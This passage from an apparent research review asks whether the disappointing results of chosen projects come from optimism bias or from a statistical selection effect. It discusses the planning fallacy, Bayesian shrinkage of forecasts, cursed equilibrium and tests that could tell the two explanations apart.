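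Few if any of these projects were unique. The researchers looked for precedents for the 59 projects that scored seven or higher and found one for each. One manager at a logistics company gave the top score to the first installation in the Czech Republic of a standard software package that the company was already running at nearly 1,000 other sites.

However, the managers answered after their projects had ended, and a manager whose budget had just doubled may well decide that the project was unique. Flyvbjerg's team accepts that its statistics cannot rule this out, but thinks it more likely that the belief came first. This is partly because managers also tended to call a project unique when its design had many unknowns or its requirements kept changing.

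Selection is another possible explanation, because these 219 projects had all won approval, and among approved projects noisier estimates mean larger overruns. A manager who ignores precedents will probably make noisier estimates, whether or not they are also more hopeful. The researchers argue that if uniqueness merely added noise, overestimates and underestimates of risk would roughly cancel out, but they would not cancel out among approved projects. Some of the overruns may also have come from deliberate understatement, since managers who called their project unique were more likely to say that the original business case had reflected political intent instead of the most likely outcome.

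### Illness, accidents and other life events

Psychologists have also done many studies that ask people about their own futures. In the usual method, introduced by Neil Weinstein, people compare their chance of, say, heart disease with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks differ, but their mean must equal the average risk, so unbiased answers should average zero. For misfortunes, the average answer is usually negative, which psychologists took as proof of unrealistic optimism.

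*Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (Harris and Hahn, 2011) showed that unbiased people can produce the same result. *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (Harris, de Molière and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. If people knew their own future perfectly, the 6% who will get the disease would answer +3, the highest number available, and the 94% who won't might answer −1. The average would be −0.76, which looks like optimism although every answer is correct. For the average to be zero, the 6% would have to answer nearly +16. Small samples add to the apparent optimism, because they are more likely to include too few of the unlucky minority than too many.

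A less obvious problem arises because people tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Suppose that 5% of people will get a disease, but everyone believes the figure is 10%. Everyone takes a test that is positive for 80% of those who will get the disease and 20% of those who won't. People who correctly combine their result with the 10% figure will put their own risk at 31% after a positive test and 3% after a negative one. Since 23% of people test positive, the average estimate of personal risk is about 9.2%. On average, people therefore put their own risk slightly below the 10% they believe is average, even though their estimate is almost twice the true 5%.

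These statistical problems should make people look pessimistic about rare good events, whereas real optimists would expect more than their share of those too. The ratings in the 2017 *Correction* to the paper by Harris and de Molière's team fit the statistical explanation. Participants rated themselves more likely than average to own a home, which they thought was common, but less likely than average to live past 90, which they thought was rare. Harris and colleagues controlled for these problems in five studies and found no remaining optimism.

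Defenders of unrealistic optimism replied that the criticism covers only part of the evidence. *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013) distinguishes studies that compare people's forecasts with other people's risks from studies that compare them with an objective standard, such as what later happened. It also distinguishes claims about individuals from claims about groups, and argues that the criticism mainly affects group-level comparisons with others. The criticism does not apply to the experiments on theses and tutorials, because they compared predicted dates with actual ones. But group-level comparisons with others are common. A COVID-19 study, *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, used them with more than 8,600 people and found an effect of 0.80 standard deviations for the risk of infection, which psychologists conventionally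 call large. Nobody can tell from the comparison alone how much of that effect is optimism.

People are optimistic about some absolute risks and pessimistic about others. *New psychology research shows people consistently underestimate how often things go wrong* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes a large project in which researchers found that people underestimate how often things fail across society. But Moore and Healy cite studies in which people overestimated their own risk of getting cancer or of dying in the coming year.

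### Good news and bad news

People might also become too optimistic by learning more from good news than from bad. In the usual experiment, participants estimate their chance of some misfortune, such as card fraud, learn how often it happens to people like them, and then estimate their own chance again. They typically change their estimate more when the rate is lower than their first estimate than when it is higher.

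Burton and colleagues, in *Optimism where there is none* (2022), repeated the experiment with neutral events, for which learning that the event is less likely than expected is neither good nor bad news. Participants still responded more to lower figures than to higher ones, which suggested that the experiment's design was producing the asymmetry.

Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, disputed this. They ran a version with 100 people and events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They chose the events and the response scale so that estimates had equal room to move up or down, and found no asymmetry. They also reanalysed the data from the four earlier experiments and concluded that the effect had appeared clearly in only one. Their case is weaker when all four experiments are combined, because one of the four methods they list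 then shows a clear asymmetry and the other three fall just short of statistical significance.

Other laboratories have also found that people revise their beliefs about bad events more after good news than after bad news. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this asymmetry in healthy people but not in people with depression, and its results for good events were inconclusive. In *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025), about 600 people responded more to good news than to bad, but the difference was only 0.16 standard deviations. About 47% gave more weight to the good news and 33% to the bad.

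The asymmetry may also depend on circumstances. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* (2025) compared groups of about 30 people in France before, during and after the pandemic. According to *Positive outlooks*, eLife's summary for general readers, people gave more weight to good news before and after the pandemic but weighed good and bad news more evenly during it. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people can stop favouring good news when a danger is close.

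### How large the bias is, and where it appears

The planning fallacy has the strongest support of the optimistic biases. It occurs when people predict how long their own work will take, even if somebody else assigned it. Its size is much less certain. The 24% overrun on the tutorial comes from 41 students with an hour's work to do who lost nothing by finishing a day late, so it is a poor guide to how far a factory or a railway will overrun.

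Overprecision is also well supported, but it would not make forecasts too high on average. People overestimated their own performance by 0.8 points out of ten on hard quizzes, but not on medium ones. This may still matter in business, where a new venture is often harder than its founders expected. The learning asymmetry is real in some groups, but it was small in the largest of these samples, and researchers still disagree about how much of it comes from the design of the experiment.

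At the imaginary firm, the finance director's case depends partly on whose work the analysts were forecasting. It is strongest if they were predicting how quickly they could get the new factories running themselves. If they were judging other people's plans, they were more like the students who watched others do the tutorial, and those students were too pessimistic.

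## Is failing to allow for selection itself a psychological error?

The chief analyst's explanation is incomplete. Choosing the ten highest of a hundred noisy forecasts makes the chosen forecasts too high on average, but this disappoints the board only if it takes them at face value. A board that knew how noisy its forecasts were, and what its proposals were usually worth, would have expected $11 million when the forecast was $15 million.

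### Marking down a high estimate

The correction is shrinkage, which moves a noisy estimate toward the average of comparable cases. In Smith and Winkler's version, the decision-maker starts with a prior, a description of how widely the true values of such projects vary and around what average. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then combines the prior with the estimate. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve, the result is simple:

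expected true value = average project + k × (estimate − average project)

Here k is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors, so it is one half when the two variances are equal. In the worked case, where the average project is worth zero and the approved tenth have estimates averaging 2.48, a forecaster who sees an estimate of 2.48 should expect 1.24, which is what such projects deliver on average. The imaginary firm's proposals were worth $7 million on average, so it should cut a forecast of $15 million by half of the $8 million excess, to $11 million.

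Picking the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring the problem back, provided the prior is right. A reader who commented on Muehlhauser's article objected that it should, because the correction only produces a new batch of estimates. But suppose the projects with an estimate of exactly 2.48 have true values that average 1.24. The board chooses by looking at estimates, so once we know a project's estimate, we learn nothing more about its true value from the fact that the board chose it. The corrected figure is therefore right on average for chosen and rejected projects alike. An unbiased estimate is right on average in a different sense, which is that repeated estimates of a project would average out to its true value. The board knows the estimate and wants the true value, so it needs the average true value of projects with that estimate.

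Shrinkage can also change which option looks best. Another commenter described ten boxes of gold coins, each with a number on the lid. One box held 50 coins and was labeled correctly. The other nine held 45 each, but the commenter had labeled each of them by adding the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die to the true number. Those nine labels ran from 36 to 60, so someone who took them at face value would have picked the box marked 60 and received 45 coins instead of 50.

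A careful chooser could have avoided the mistake without opening a box. The dice produce errors with a variance of 66.5, and the nine labels have a variance of about 71.5, so nearly all the differences between the labels are probably noise. That makes k about 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to about 49, just below the reliable 50. Estimating the prior from the batch is a simple form of hierarchical modelling, which Gelman and two co-authors proposed as one remedy for the same problem in decision trees.

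### Do people take estimates at face value?

The statistical explanation of disappointment thus requires that people fail to make the correction, and experiments suggest that such people are common. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova, reports four studies of students and managers. In one, described in Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, people looked at listing sheets from recent house sales, chose the house they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They guessed too high, compared with people who estimated the price of a single house assigned at random. According to the Association for Psychological Science, across tasks that included job candidates' scores and jars of money, participants were generally unbiased when they judged options separately but overestimated the best-looking option in a set. The overestimates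 grew when the options were more numerous or closer together in true value, as expected statistically if people make no correction.

Feiler and Tong (2022), in *From Noise to Bias*, extended the work to product launches. They gave some participants equivalent information in a more complicated form, which made their forecasts noisier and led them to overestimate demand for the chosen products by more. Under certain conditions, a product picked at random earned more than one that people chose, because people who had overestimated demand then produced too much. Having a second person forecast demand for the chosen product reduced the problem significantly, even when both people had the same information, because the second person's random errors had not influenced the choice.

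A different psychological process might produce some of these results. Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) argue in *When deciding creates overconfidence* that people distort information while they are deciding, and that this makes them overconfident. Tong's team found that people overestimated the houses they went on to choose even before choosing them. This is evidence against the idea that people raise their estimate of an option afterwards to justify choosing it, but weaker evidence against distortion during the decision. Such distortion would not, however, affect someone who judges a single house, or who forecasts a product that somebody else has already chosen.

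### What other people's choices reveal

When several people judge the same thing, correcting for selection also means working out what the others must have known. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005) models players who fail to do this. These players correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how much those actions depend on the others' private information.

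Eyster and Rabin's example is a used car offered at $1,000. The seller knows whether it is a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $2,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the buyer. The buyer knows only that the two kinds are equally common. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so every car sold is a lemon, and a rational buyer refuses. A fully "cursed" buyer knows that half of all owners will sell but treats them as a random half, values the car at $1,500, and buys it. Eyster and Rabin measure the strength of the error with a number, χ, from 0 (no error) to 1 (fully cursed). A buyer with a given χ values the car at $1,500 × χ, and buys if χ is above two thirds.

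They compared the theory with data from experiments including auctions, trading games and jury votes. Any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than full rationality, except in one condition of one experiment. In auctions with many bidders, the theory predicts that the average winning bid will exceed the average value of the prize, even though no bidder in the model is optimistic by disposition. Cursed people can also be too cautious. Where good cars sell at high prices, a cursed buyer may refuse to pay a high price because he fails to see that it leads sellers to offer better cars.

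Cohen and Li (2022) modify the theory so that people learn from events they observe and neglect only what they could infer from hypothetical ones. This distinction matters for the lone actors in the unilateralist's curse. Someone who watches nine colleagues examine a plan and reject it will probably treat that as evidence against the plan, but someone who must decide without seeing the others has to imagine them holding back and ask why they would. In Cohen and Li's theory, people skip that step.

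The theory does not explain the board's mistake, though. Eyster and Rabin show that cursed and rational players behave identically when no player's payoff depends on what the others know. A board ranking a list of forecasts has no rival's behaviour to interpret, so its mistake must be more basic, such as forgetting that its choice favours overestimates.

### When nobody knows the average project

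A board might understand selection and still not know how much to lower its forecasts. Several of Muehlhauser's readers raised this difficulty, which is greatest for unprecedented projects because there are no similar cases to average. Even plentiful data do not remove it entirely. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) work at Meta, where engineers run online experiments on a large scale and can base their priors on past results. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, they still warn that Bayesian corrections are arguably "especially susceptible" to a poor choice of prior under selection, and they add an adjustment for each experiment to limit the effect of a poor prior.

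In the equal-variance case, a board that believes the average project is worth 1, when the true average is 0, will respond to an estimate of 2.48 by expecting 1.74, and will get 1.24 on average. A board that believes the average is −1 will expect 0.74 and do better than it expected. Not knowing the true average can therefore produce errors in either direction. But the first board will approve projects more often, because it accepts any estimate above −1 while the second requires an estimate above +1. An observer who looks only at approved projects will therefore see more of the first board's work, so selection favours priors that are too high as well as estimates that are too high.

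When a project is unlike any other, it is hard to call someone irrational for not knowing the average value of similar projects. Taking the estimate at face value is harder to excuse, because it amounts to assuming that, before the analysis, the project was as likely to be worth a trillion dollars as a million.

### Rational people who disagree

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, argues that overoptimism need not involve an error of reasoning. In the model, each person picks whichever of several actions they think is most likely to succeed. People have different priors, so they disagree about each action's chances even without private information. Each person is therefore more likely to pick an action whose chances they overestimate than one whose chances they underestimate.

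Suppose that three designs for a new battery each have a 50% chance of working. Each founder of a battery company is equally likely to estimate a design's chance at 40% or 60%, independently for each design. Averaged over all the designs, founders' estimates are exactly right. But seven founders in eight will give at least one design 60%, and every founder picks the design they rate highest, so their average confidence in the chosen design is 57.5%. A founder who gives a rival's chosen design 40% will think the rival too hopeful, and the rival may well think the same of the founder.

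Shrinkage does not help these founders the way it helps the board. The board's forecast is a noisy measurement, which the board can combine with what it already believed. A founder's 60% is what the founder believes after taking everything into account, so the founder sees nothing left to correct. Only someone with a different prior or a record of results can see the overoptimism.

The same mechanism makes it hard to learn from mistakes. A founder who was 60% sure of success finds failure more surprising than an outsider would, so is quicker to blame bad luck. Van den Steen's earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), derives this pattern, shows how it hinders learning, and explains why two partners' estimates of their own contributions often add up to more than 100%.

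In *Rational Disagreement*, Al-Najjar and Uhlig (2026) describe people who know the overall record and still disagree about who will do well. For example, a hundred founders might all know that 20 of them will succeed, while each puts their own chance at 40%. Any one of them could be right, but they can't all be, since that would imply 40 successes. Showing them the failure rate would not change their estimates, because they already accept it.

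Many economists would reject Van den Steen's starting point. They usually assume that rational people share a prior and disagree only because they have seen different evidence. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann's version, that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". Hanson (2006) argues for this assumption in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*. A person's prior has a cause, such as genes or upbringing, and the person can have beliefs about that cause. In a blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson imagines learning that someone had just randomly altered your brain with a probe. You would have no reason to trust the beliefs this gave you. Similarly, if chance made one founder optimistic and another pessimistic, neither has a reason to favour their own prior. Hanson concludes that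 rational people who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

Under this argument, founders can still reasonably hold different priors if they also disagree about where those priors came from. One founder may believe that ten years in a battery laboratory gave them better instincts than a rival got from ten years in finance, and may be right. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on Hanson's paper, calls the argument itself "not clearly right", but accepts that it would strongly support common priors if it were right.

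If Hanson is right, founders with no special reason to trust their own instincts should treat their confidence as one noisy estimate among many. Each would then move to the average belief of 50%, and the overoptimism would disappear. Van den Steen's founders are free of error only if they have good reason to trust themselves over their rivals, or if rational people don't need such a reason.

### Too sure of a noisy estimate

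Overprecision connects the psychological evidence to the arithmetic of selection, because people who underestimate the noise in an estimate will shrink it too little. In the table, the estimate is 2.48, the average project is worth zero, and the true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Only the decision-maker's belief about the errors changes.

| Believed standard deviation of errors | Share of the estimate kept | Expected value | Average true value | Forecast error after shrinkage |
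|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (face value) | 100% | 2.48 | 1.24 | +1.24 |
| 0.5 (too sure) | 80% | 1.98 | 1.24 | +0.74 |
| 1 (correct) | 50% | 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 2 (not sure enough) | 20% | 0.50 | 1.24 | −0.74 |

For an estimate of −2.48, the signs reverse. The decision-maker who is too sure expects −1.98 from a project that is really worth −1.24 on average, and so is too pessimistic. Across all candidates these errors cancel out, so overprecision alone does not create an optimistic bias. But nobody goes ahead with a project that looks like a heavy loss, so selection removes most of the pessimistic errors and keeps the optimistic ones.

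Moore and Healy's students gave 90% ranges that contained the right score 73% of the time. If a board's ranges around its raw estimates were equally poor, and its errors followed a bell curve, it would put the standard deviation of those errors at about two thirds of the true value. It would then expect 1.71 from the project in the table, an overestimate of 0.47, which is more than a third of the error from ignoring noise altogether. Quiz scores are weak evidence about boards, but the calculation suggests that ordinary overprecision could cause a substantial part of the disappointment even among people who try to correct for selection.

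The noise and the excess certainty may have the same cause. In *A Behavioral Model of Forecasting*, Tong and Feiler assume that people imagine a few possible outcomes and treat that small sample as if it represented all the possibilities. Suppose a manager imagines three levels of demand for a product, drawn at random from the real possibilities. Their average will be too high or too low by chance, which makes the forecast noisy. Their variance will also be, on average, only two thirds of the true variance, so demand will tend to look more predictable than it is.

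Even people who follow Bayes' rule can be overprecise. *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* considers people with different priors about how reliable their sources are. They sensibly give most weight to the sources they think most reliable, which are disproportionately the ones whose reliability they overestimate. This selection effect on evidence resembles the one on projects, and the resulting overprecision tends to increase as people gather more data.

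### A lean before the choice or only after it

Naivety about selection and overprecision are both psychological, so the two explanations do not divide neatly into psychology and statistics. Records of forecasts might reveal when the optimism appears. Optimism bias is present before anyone chooses, as it was with Buehler's computer tutorial. Noise, overprecision and Van den Steen's independent differences in priors leave the average error at zero until someone chooses. Distortion during a decision is also psychological, but it would be absent from forecasts by people with no choice to make.

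An overly optimistic prior can reflect either selection or optimism bias. If founders' priors vary around the truth, they are too optimistic on average only among those who go ahead. If a whole industry shares the same overly optimistic prior, its expectations will be too high on average even for the projects it turns down.

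## Which observations could tell selection from optimism?

Optimism bias exists before the choice and the selection effect arises only after it, so the two explanations sometimes predict different errors. The differences are easiest to calculate for two hypothetical worlds with the same average disappointment.

In world A, the forecasters are unbiased and the board approves the tenth of projects with the highest estimates. True values and errors both follow bell curves with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. This is the equal-variance example, so the estimates for approved projects are 1.24 too high on average. World B has the same projects and noise, but its forecasters are optimists who add 1.24 to every estimate. Its board approves a tenth of the projects by lottery, so the estimates for approved projects are also 1.24 too high on average.

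An auditor who knew the true values of the rejected projects could easily tell the worlds apart. In world A, the errors average zero across all candidates, so they average −0.14 for the rejected projects. In world B, the errors for the rejected projects average +1.24, the same as for the approved projects.

Rivals sometimes build projects that a board has rejected, but these are not a random sample of the rejects. Suppose a second firm in world A has the same hurdle and makes its own independent estimates. The rejects it builds are better than most, and the first firm will have underestimated them by about 0.42 on average, three times the average for all rejects.

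### Approving more projects, or fewer

If the board in world A approves half of the projects instead of a tenth, the average error falls to 0.56. In world B it stays at 1.24, however many projects win the lottery.

Eliasson and Fosgerau prove a general version of this result, as one of four propositions about unbiased forecasts:

- Forecasts for the projects that go ahead are too high on average.
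- Raising the hurdle increases this average error.
- If noise is simply added to the true value, the average error among chosen projects is smaller for projects with higher true values.
- If better projects tend to get higher forecasts, the chosen projects are better on average than a random project, and raising the hurdle increases their advantage.

The first two hold because a project of a given value needs at least a certain amount of luck to pass, and a higher hurdle raises that amount.

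Software projects allow a rough comparison of strong and weak selection. According to InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, an article by the researcher Magne Jørgensen, software projects overrun by about 30% on average. Developers tend to underestimate the work when they bid against others on price, but not when they work in-house, where they may even overestimate it. We would expect this if clients pick the bidders who have underestimated most. But bidders also have more reason than in-house developers to understate the work deliberately. Comparing a company's well-funded years with its lean ones raises the same problem, because when money is short, projects face a higher hurdle for approval and the people proposing them are more tempted to pad their forecasts.

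Reducing the noise also weakens selection. Halving the standard deviation of the errors lowers the average error from 1.24 to 0.39 in world A and leaves it unchanged in world B. In practice, forecasts are usually least noisy for familiar projects, but those are also the projects where sponsors would find it hardest to get away with a false figure and clients are less likely to change the design.

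### Estimating the chosen projects again

An auditor can also ask for a fresh estimate of each approved project. In world A, the original estimates of approved projects average 2.48. If the new estimates have independent errors, they average 1.24, the projects' true average value, because the new errors did not affect which projects were approved. In world B, if the forecasters remain as optimistic after approval as before, the new estimates average 1.24, the same as the old ones, although the projects are worth zero on average.

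We can see the fall between the two estimates long before the projects are finished. It can also separate the effects of selection and optimism when both are present. Suppose forecasters add 0.5 to every estimate and the board approves the top tenth. The first estimates average 2.98, the second 1.74 and the true values 1.24. Selection accounts for the fall of 1.24 between the estimates, and optimism for the remaining 0.5 between the second estimates and the true values.

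The calculation fails if the two estimates share mistakes. If half of the variance of the errors comes from something both estimators relied on, such as the same traffic survey, the second estimates in world A average 1.86, and the remaining error of 0.62 looks like optimism. Misrepresentation has the opposite effect. A sponsor who exaggerated the expected profit to win approval may give an honest estimate afterwards, and the resulting fall looks like selection. Expected profit can also fall because the design grew, and this looks like selection too. A railway station that gains two platforms between estimates will cost more even if the first estimate was perfect for the original station.

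A careful auditor would therefore give the original design to estimators who don't know the first estimate or whether the board approved the project. They could also estimate rejected projects, because this doesn't require building them. In world A, the second estimates of rejected projects would be 0.14 higher on average than the first, and in world B they would be the same.

### Sorting the finished projects

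Projects with the highest forecasts disappoint most in both worlds, so the popular practice of checking for this pattern can't tell optimism from selection. In world A, approved projects with a forecast of 2 have an average error of 1, and those with a forecast of 4 have an average error of 2. In world B, the average errors are 1.62 and 2.62. Each extra point of forecast adds half a point to the average error in both worlds, because a high forecast is partly the result of luck, even if nobody uses it to choose projects.

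The same pattern appears in an experiment that Jørgensen describes in a set of slides, *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*. Twenty developers estimated and then completed the same five tasks, and the lower the estimate, the higher the risk of an overrun. No client had chosen among the developers, so selection cannot explain this. Noise alone would produce it, so it isn't evidence that the developers were optimistic on average. But it does show that a client who always hired the lowest bidder would face a higher risk of an overrun. In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects* (2013), Jørgensen concludes from a statistical model and an experiment of this kind that selection could explain much of the overrun in software projects, though the evidence from real projects could be explained in other ways.

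Sorting by true value is more promising. In world A, a project truly worth zero needs a very lucky estimate to be approved, so the average error among such approved projects is 2.21. The average falls to 1.38 for approved projects worth 1, 0.68 for those worth 2 and 0.22 for those worth 3, which needed little luck. In world B, the average error is 1.24 at every true value. Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest this test because it needs data only on completed projects.

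However, auditors see only results, which combine a project's true value with luck that came after the decision. Suppose this later luck has a standard deviation of 1 in world B. Projects that deliver 2 have had good luck worth 1 on average, so their forecasts appear only 0.24 too high. Projects that deliver −2 have had equally bad luck, so their forecasts appear 2.24 too high. The error then falls as results improve, as it does in world A, even though the board chose by lottery. The test is therefore reliable only where later luck is small compared with the differences between projects.

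Research on whether large projects overrun more than small ones has a similar problem. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, found that the answer depends on how researchers measure size. Studies that sort projects by actual cost report larger percentage overruns on larger projects, while studies that sort by estimated cost report smaller overruns or no difference. An overrun raises a project's actual cost but not its estimated cost, so it makes the project count as larger only in the first kind of study. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that these studies are not reliable evidence of a bias related to size, although controlled experiments with small tasks suggest that people underestimate the larger tasks by more.

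### People who decided not to try

The same problem arises when people choose whether to start a business. Hogarth and Karelaia, in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, model people who judge their own skill imperfectly and enter a market if they think they are good enough. Even if these judgements are unbiased, on average those who enter have overestimated their skill and those who stay out have underestimated it, but nobody sees the businesses they would have run.

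Surveys of entrepreneurs therefore reveal little about people in general. Hogarth and Karelaia cite one in which 81% of 2,994 entrepreneurs put their chance of success at 70% or more, and a third were certain of it. The survey left out everyone who had considered starting a business and decided against it. In the model, most entrants to a difficult market can overestimate their skill even if potential entrants underestimate theirs on average. When potential entrants underrated themselves by an average of 0.9 standard deviations, 22% of those who entered the most difficult market still failed.

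Hogarth and Karelaia also question the interpretation of an experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo. Players decided whether to enter a market with a limited number of places, and entrants earned more the higher they ranked. More players entered when ranks depended on a test of skill than when ranks were random, which Camerer and Lovallo took as evidence of overconfidence. But a player who knows nothing about their future rank has good reason to stay out of a crowded market, while a player with some evidence of skill may have good reason to enter. Even with unbiased judgements, the share of people who enter the model's most difficult market rises from 0.1% if they know nothing about their skill to 6.7% if their judgements have a correlation of 0.9 with it.

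An experimenter can avoid the problem by asking all the players to estimate their scores before they decide whether to enter, and then testing everyone, including those who stay out. Outside the laboratory, people who stay out rarely take the test.

### Changing the incentives

Removing the incentive to win approval should remove most deliberate understatement. Suppose the board in world A sends half of its proposals, chosen at random, to outside estimators who earn the same fee whatever the board decides. The board then approves the projects with the highest estimates, whoever made them. If the outsiders are unbiased and as noisy as the firm's own analysts, their estimates of the approved projects will also be 1.24 too high on average. If the insiders' errors come entirely from padding and the board chooses by lottery, the outsiders' average error will be zero.

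Sincere optimism may also disappear when the incentive is removed. The students who watched others do Buehler's computer tutorial had no reason to want an early finish, and they were too pessimistic. An error that disappears with the incentive may therefore come from either wishful thinking or dishonesty.

The board must also use the outsiders' estimates when it chooses projects. If the outsiders estimate only projects it has already approved, their errors will average zero even in world A, for the same reason that a fresh estimate is right on average. An auditor might then wrongly accuse the insiders of wishful thinking or lying.

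Outsiders paid a flat fee may still not be neutral, since they may want more work from the sponsor or depend on the sponsor's data. Design changes after approval would cause overruns no matter who made the estimate, so those overruns could be mistaken for a selection effect.

### Assigning the projects

The computer tutorial gave good evidence of bias because the students could not choose it. A company could run a similar test by approving a few proposals by lottery. In world A, the estimates for the winners would be right on average, and in world B they would be 1.24 too high.

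The lottery has to include all the proposals. In world A, a borderline proposal has an estimate of about 1.81 and an average error of about 0.91. If the board drew only from borderline proposals, because a random choice does little harm there, that error would remain, and the board could easily mistake it for optimism.

Sponsors' estimates would also still include padding if they wrote them before they knew about the lottery. A company's lottery would not prevent changes in scope, but a researcher can avoid them by setting a fixed task.

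### Watching people gain experience

The effect of experience is harder to interpret. In world B, optimists who learn from their results should become less optimistic, so the error should shrink. But people who take the inside view tend to ignore their past results, so an error that persists does not rule out optimism. In world A, the forecasters have no bias to unlearn, but the disappointment could still shrink if experience makes their estimates less noisy or teaches the board to mark down high ones.

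Comparing veterans with beginners creates a further selection effect, because the people who overestimated themselves most are more likely to have failed and left. In Hogarth and Karelaia's most difficult market, with a correlation of 0.9 between judgement and skill, those who failed had overestimated their skill by an average of 0.9 standard deviations, and those who succeeded by 0.1. The survivors would look more realistic than newcomers even if nobody had learned anything. To measure learning, a researcher therefore has to follow the same people over time. Even then, a sponsor's forecasts may change only because the sponsor has learned how much padding the board will tolerate.

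### Costs with a long upper tail

Overruns can occur without optimism, selection or dishonesty if estimators give the most likely cost. Few projects cost much less than estimated, but some cost several times as much, and these raise the average above the most likely cost.

Jørgensen's *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias* gives the example of a software project that will most likely take 162 hours of work. The median is 209 hours and the average is 236. An estimator who correctly gives the most likely figure will be 74 hours too low on average, and about 69% of such projects will overrun. The same underestimation would occur with rejected and assigned projects, so it would look like optimism in most of the comparisons above.

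The gap becomes more noticeable when planners add up the parts of a project. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen point out in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that only estimates of the average can safely be summed. If a project has ten independent tasks like Jørgensen's, the most likely times add up to 1,620 hours, but the project takes 2,360 hours on average and will almost always overrun.

An auditor should therefore find out whether the estimators were trying to give the most likely cost, the median or the average. The measured bias also depends on how the auditor calculates percentages. In Jørgensen's example, an estimator who correctly gives the average of 236 hours appears to have overestimated the work by 28% if the auditor divides each error by the actual hours. If the auditor divides by the estimated hours, the average error is zero.

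Long tails can occur together with other causes of cost overruns. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, finds that cost changes during planning are highly skewed, with a long tail of large increases. But Eliasson attributes the general tendency for costs to rise to governments committing to projects before anyone has assessed them thoroughly, which also gives the people who would benefit from the projects more opportunity to understate the costs.

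### The tests side by side

The table gives the average error for each test, except where it describes a pattern instead. The last column lists other causes that could mislead an auditor.

| Test | World A: selection | World B: optimism | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the true value of rejected projects | −0.14 | +1.24 | Padding or skewed costs can look like optimism |
| Approve half instead of a tenth | 0.56 | 1.24 | Less padding when money is plentiful can look like selection |
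| Halve the noise | 0.39 | 1.24 | Less padding or fewer design changes on familiar projects can look like selection |
| Make a fresh estimate after approval | 0 | 1.24 | An end to padding or a larger design can look like selection; shared mistakes and skewed costs can look like optimism |
| Sort completed projects by forecast | Highest disappoint most | Highest disappoint most | The pattern is the same in both worlds |
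| Sort completed projects by true value | Error falls as value rises | Error stays the same | Later luck, including design changes and extreme costs, can look like selection |
| Use estimators with nothing to gain | 1.24 | 0 if the optimism is wishful, 1.24 if it is a general habit | An end to padding can look like wishful optimism; design changes and skewed costs can look like selection |
| Assign projects at random | 0 | 1.24 | Padding, design changes or skewed costs can look like optimism |
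| Follow the same people as they gain experience | Falls if noise falls or the board corrects for it | Falls if people learn | Changes in padding or design can look like learning; skewed costs can hide it |

### Why completed projects are not enough

Most records leave out rejected projects, which makes it impossible to tell how much selection and optimism each contributed. In their study of Swedish transport proposals, Eliasson and Fosgerau had to simulate the forecast errors because they had no database of forecasts and results for both chosen and rejected projects.

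Suppose an auditor in world B has a long record of completed projects. Those with a forecast of 3 were worth 0.88 on average, and those with a forecast of 4 were worth 1.38. These results could come from optimistic forecasters and candidates worth zero on average, or from unbiased forecasters with the same noise and candidates worth −1.24 on average. A mixture fits equally well, with estimates 0.62 too high and candidates worth −0.62 on average. More completed projects would not help the auditor tell which explanation is right, unless the auditor also knew what the candidates were like or how the board had chosen among them.

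A company can do better if it keeps the forecasts for rejected projects, even though it never learns their results. The auditor can use the completed projects to calculate the average result at each forecast, and apply that relationship to all the candidates, including the rejected ones. In world B, the forecasts for all the candidates average 1.24. A project with that forecast is worth zero on average, so the auditor correctly finds a bias of 1.24. If the forecasters were unbiased and the candidates were worth −1.24 on average, the forecasts would also average −1.24, and the auditor would find no bias.

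This calculation assumes that the relationship between forecasts and results is the same for low forecasts as for high ones. In world A the auditor cannot check this, because the board never approves a project with a forecast below 1.81. The calculation also fails if the board knew something that the forecasts left out, such as which managers were competent. It cannot include ideas that the staff dropped before anyone wrote down a forecast.

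## What do companies' capital budgeting records show?

Capital budgeting is how a company decides which long-term investments to make, such as factories, machines and new products. Analysts forecast what a proposed project will cost and bring in, and managers approve or reject it. Some companies later carry out a post-audit, which compares an approved project's forecast with its results.

### The case for cautious managers

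The selection argument in capital budgeting goes back to Brown's *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* (1974) and a follow-up, *The Rate of Return of Selected Investment Projects* (1978). Brown and Smidt explained why adopted projects look overestimated. Miller (1978, 1987) used examples to suggest that managers should therefore demand more from a project than its forecast seems to require.

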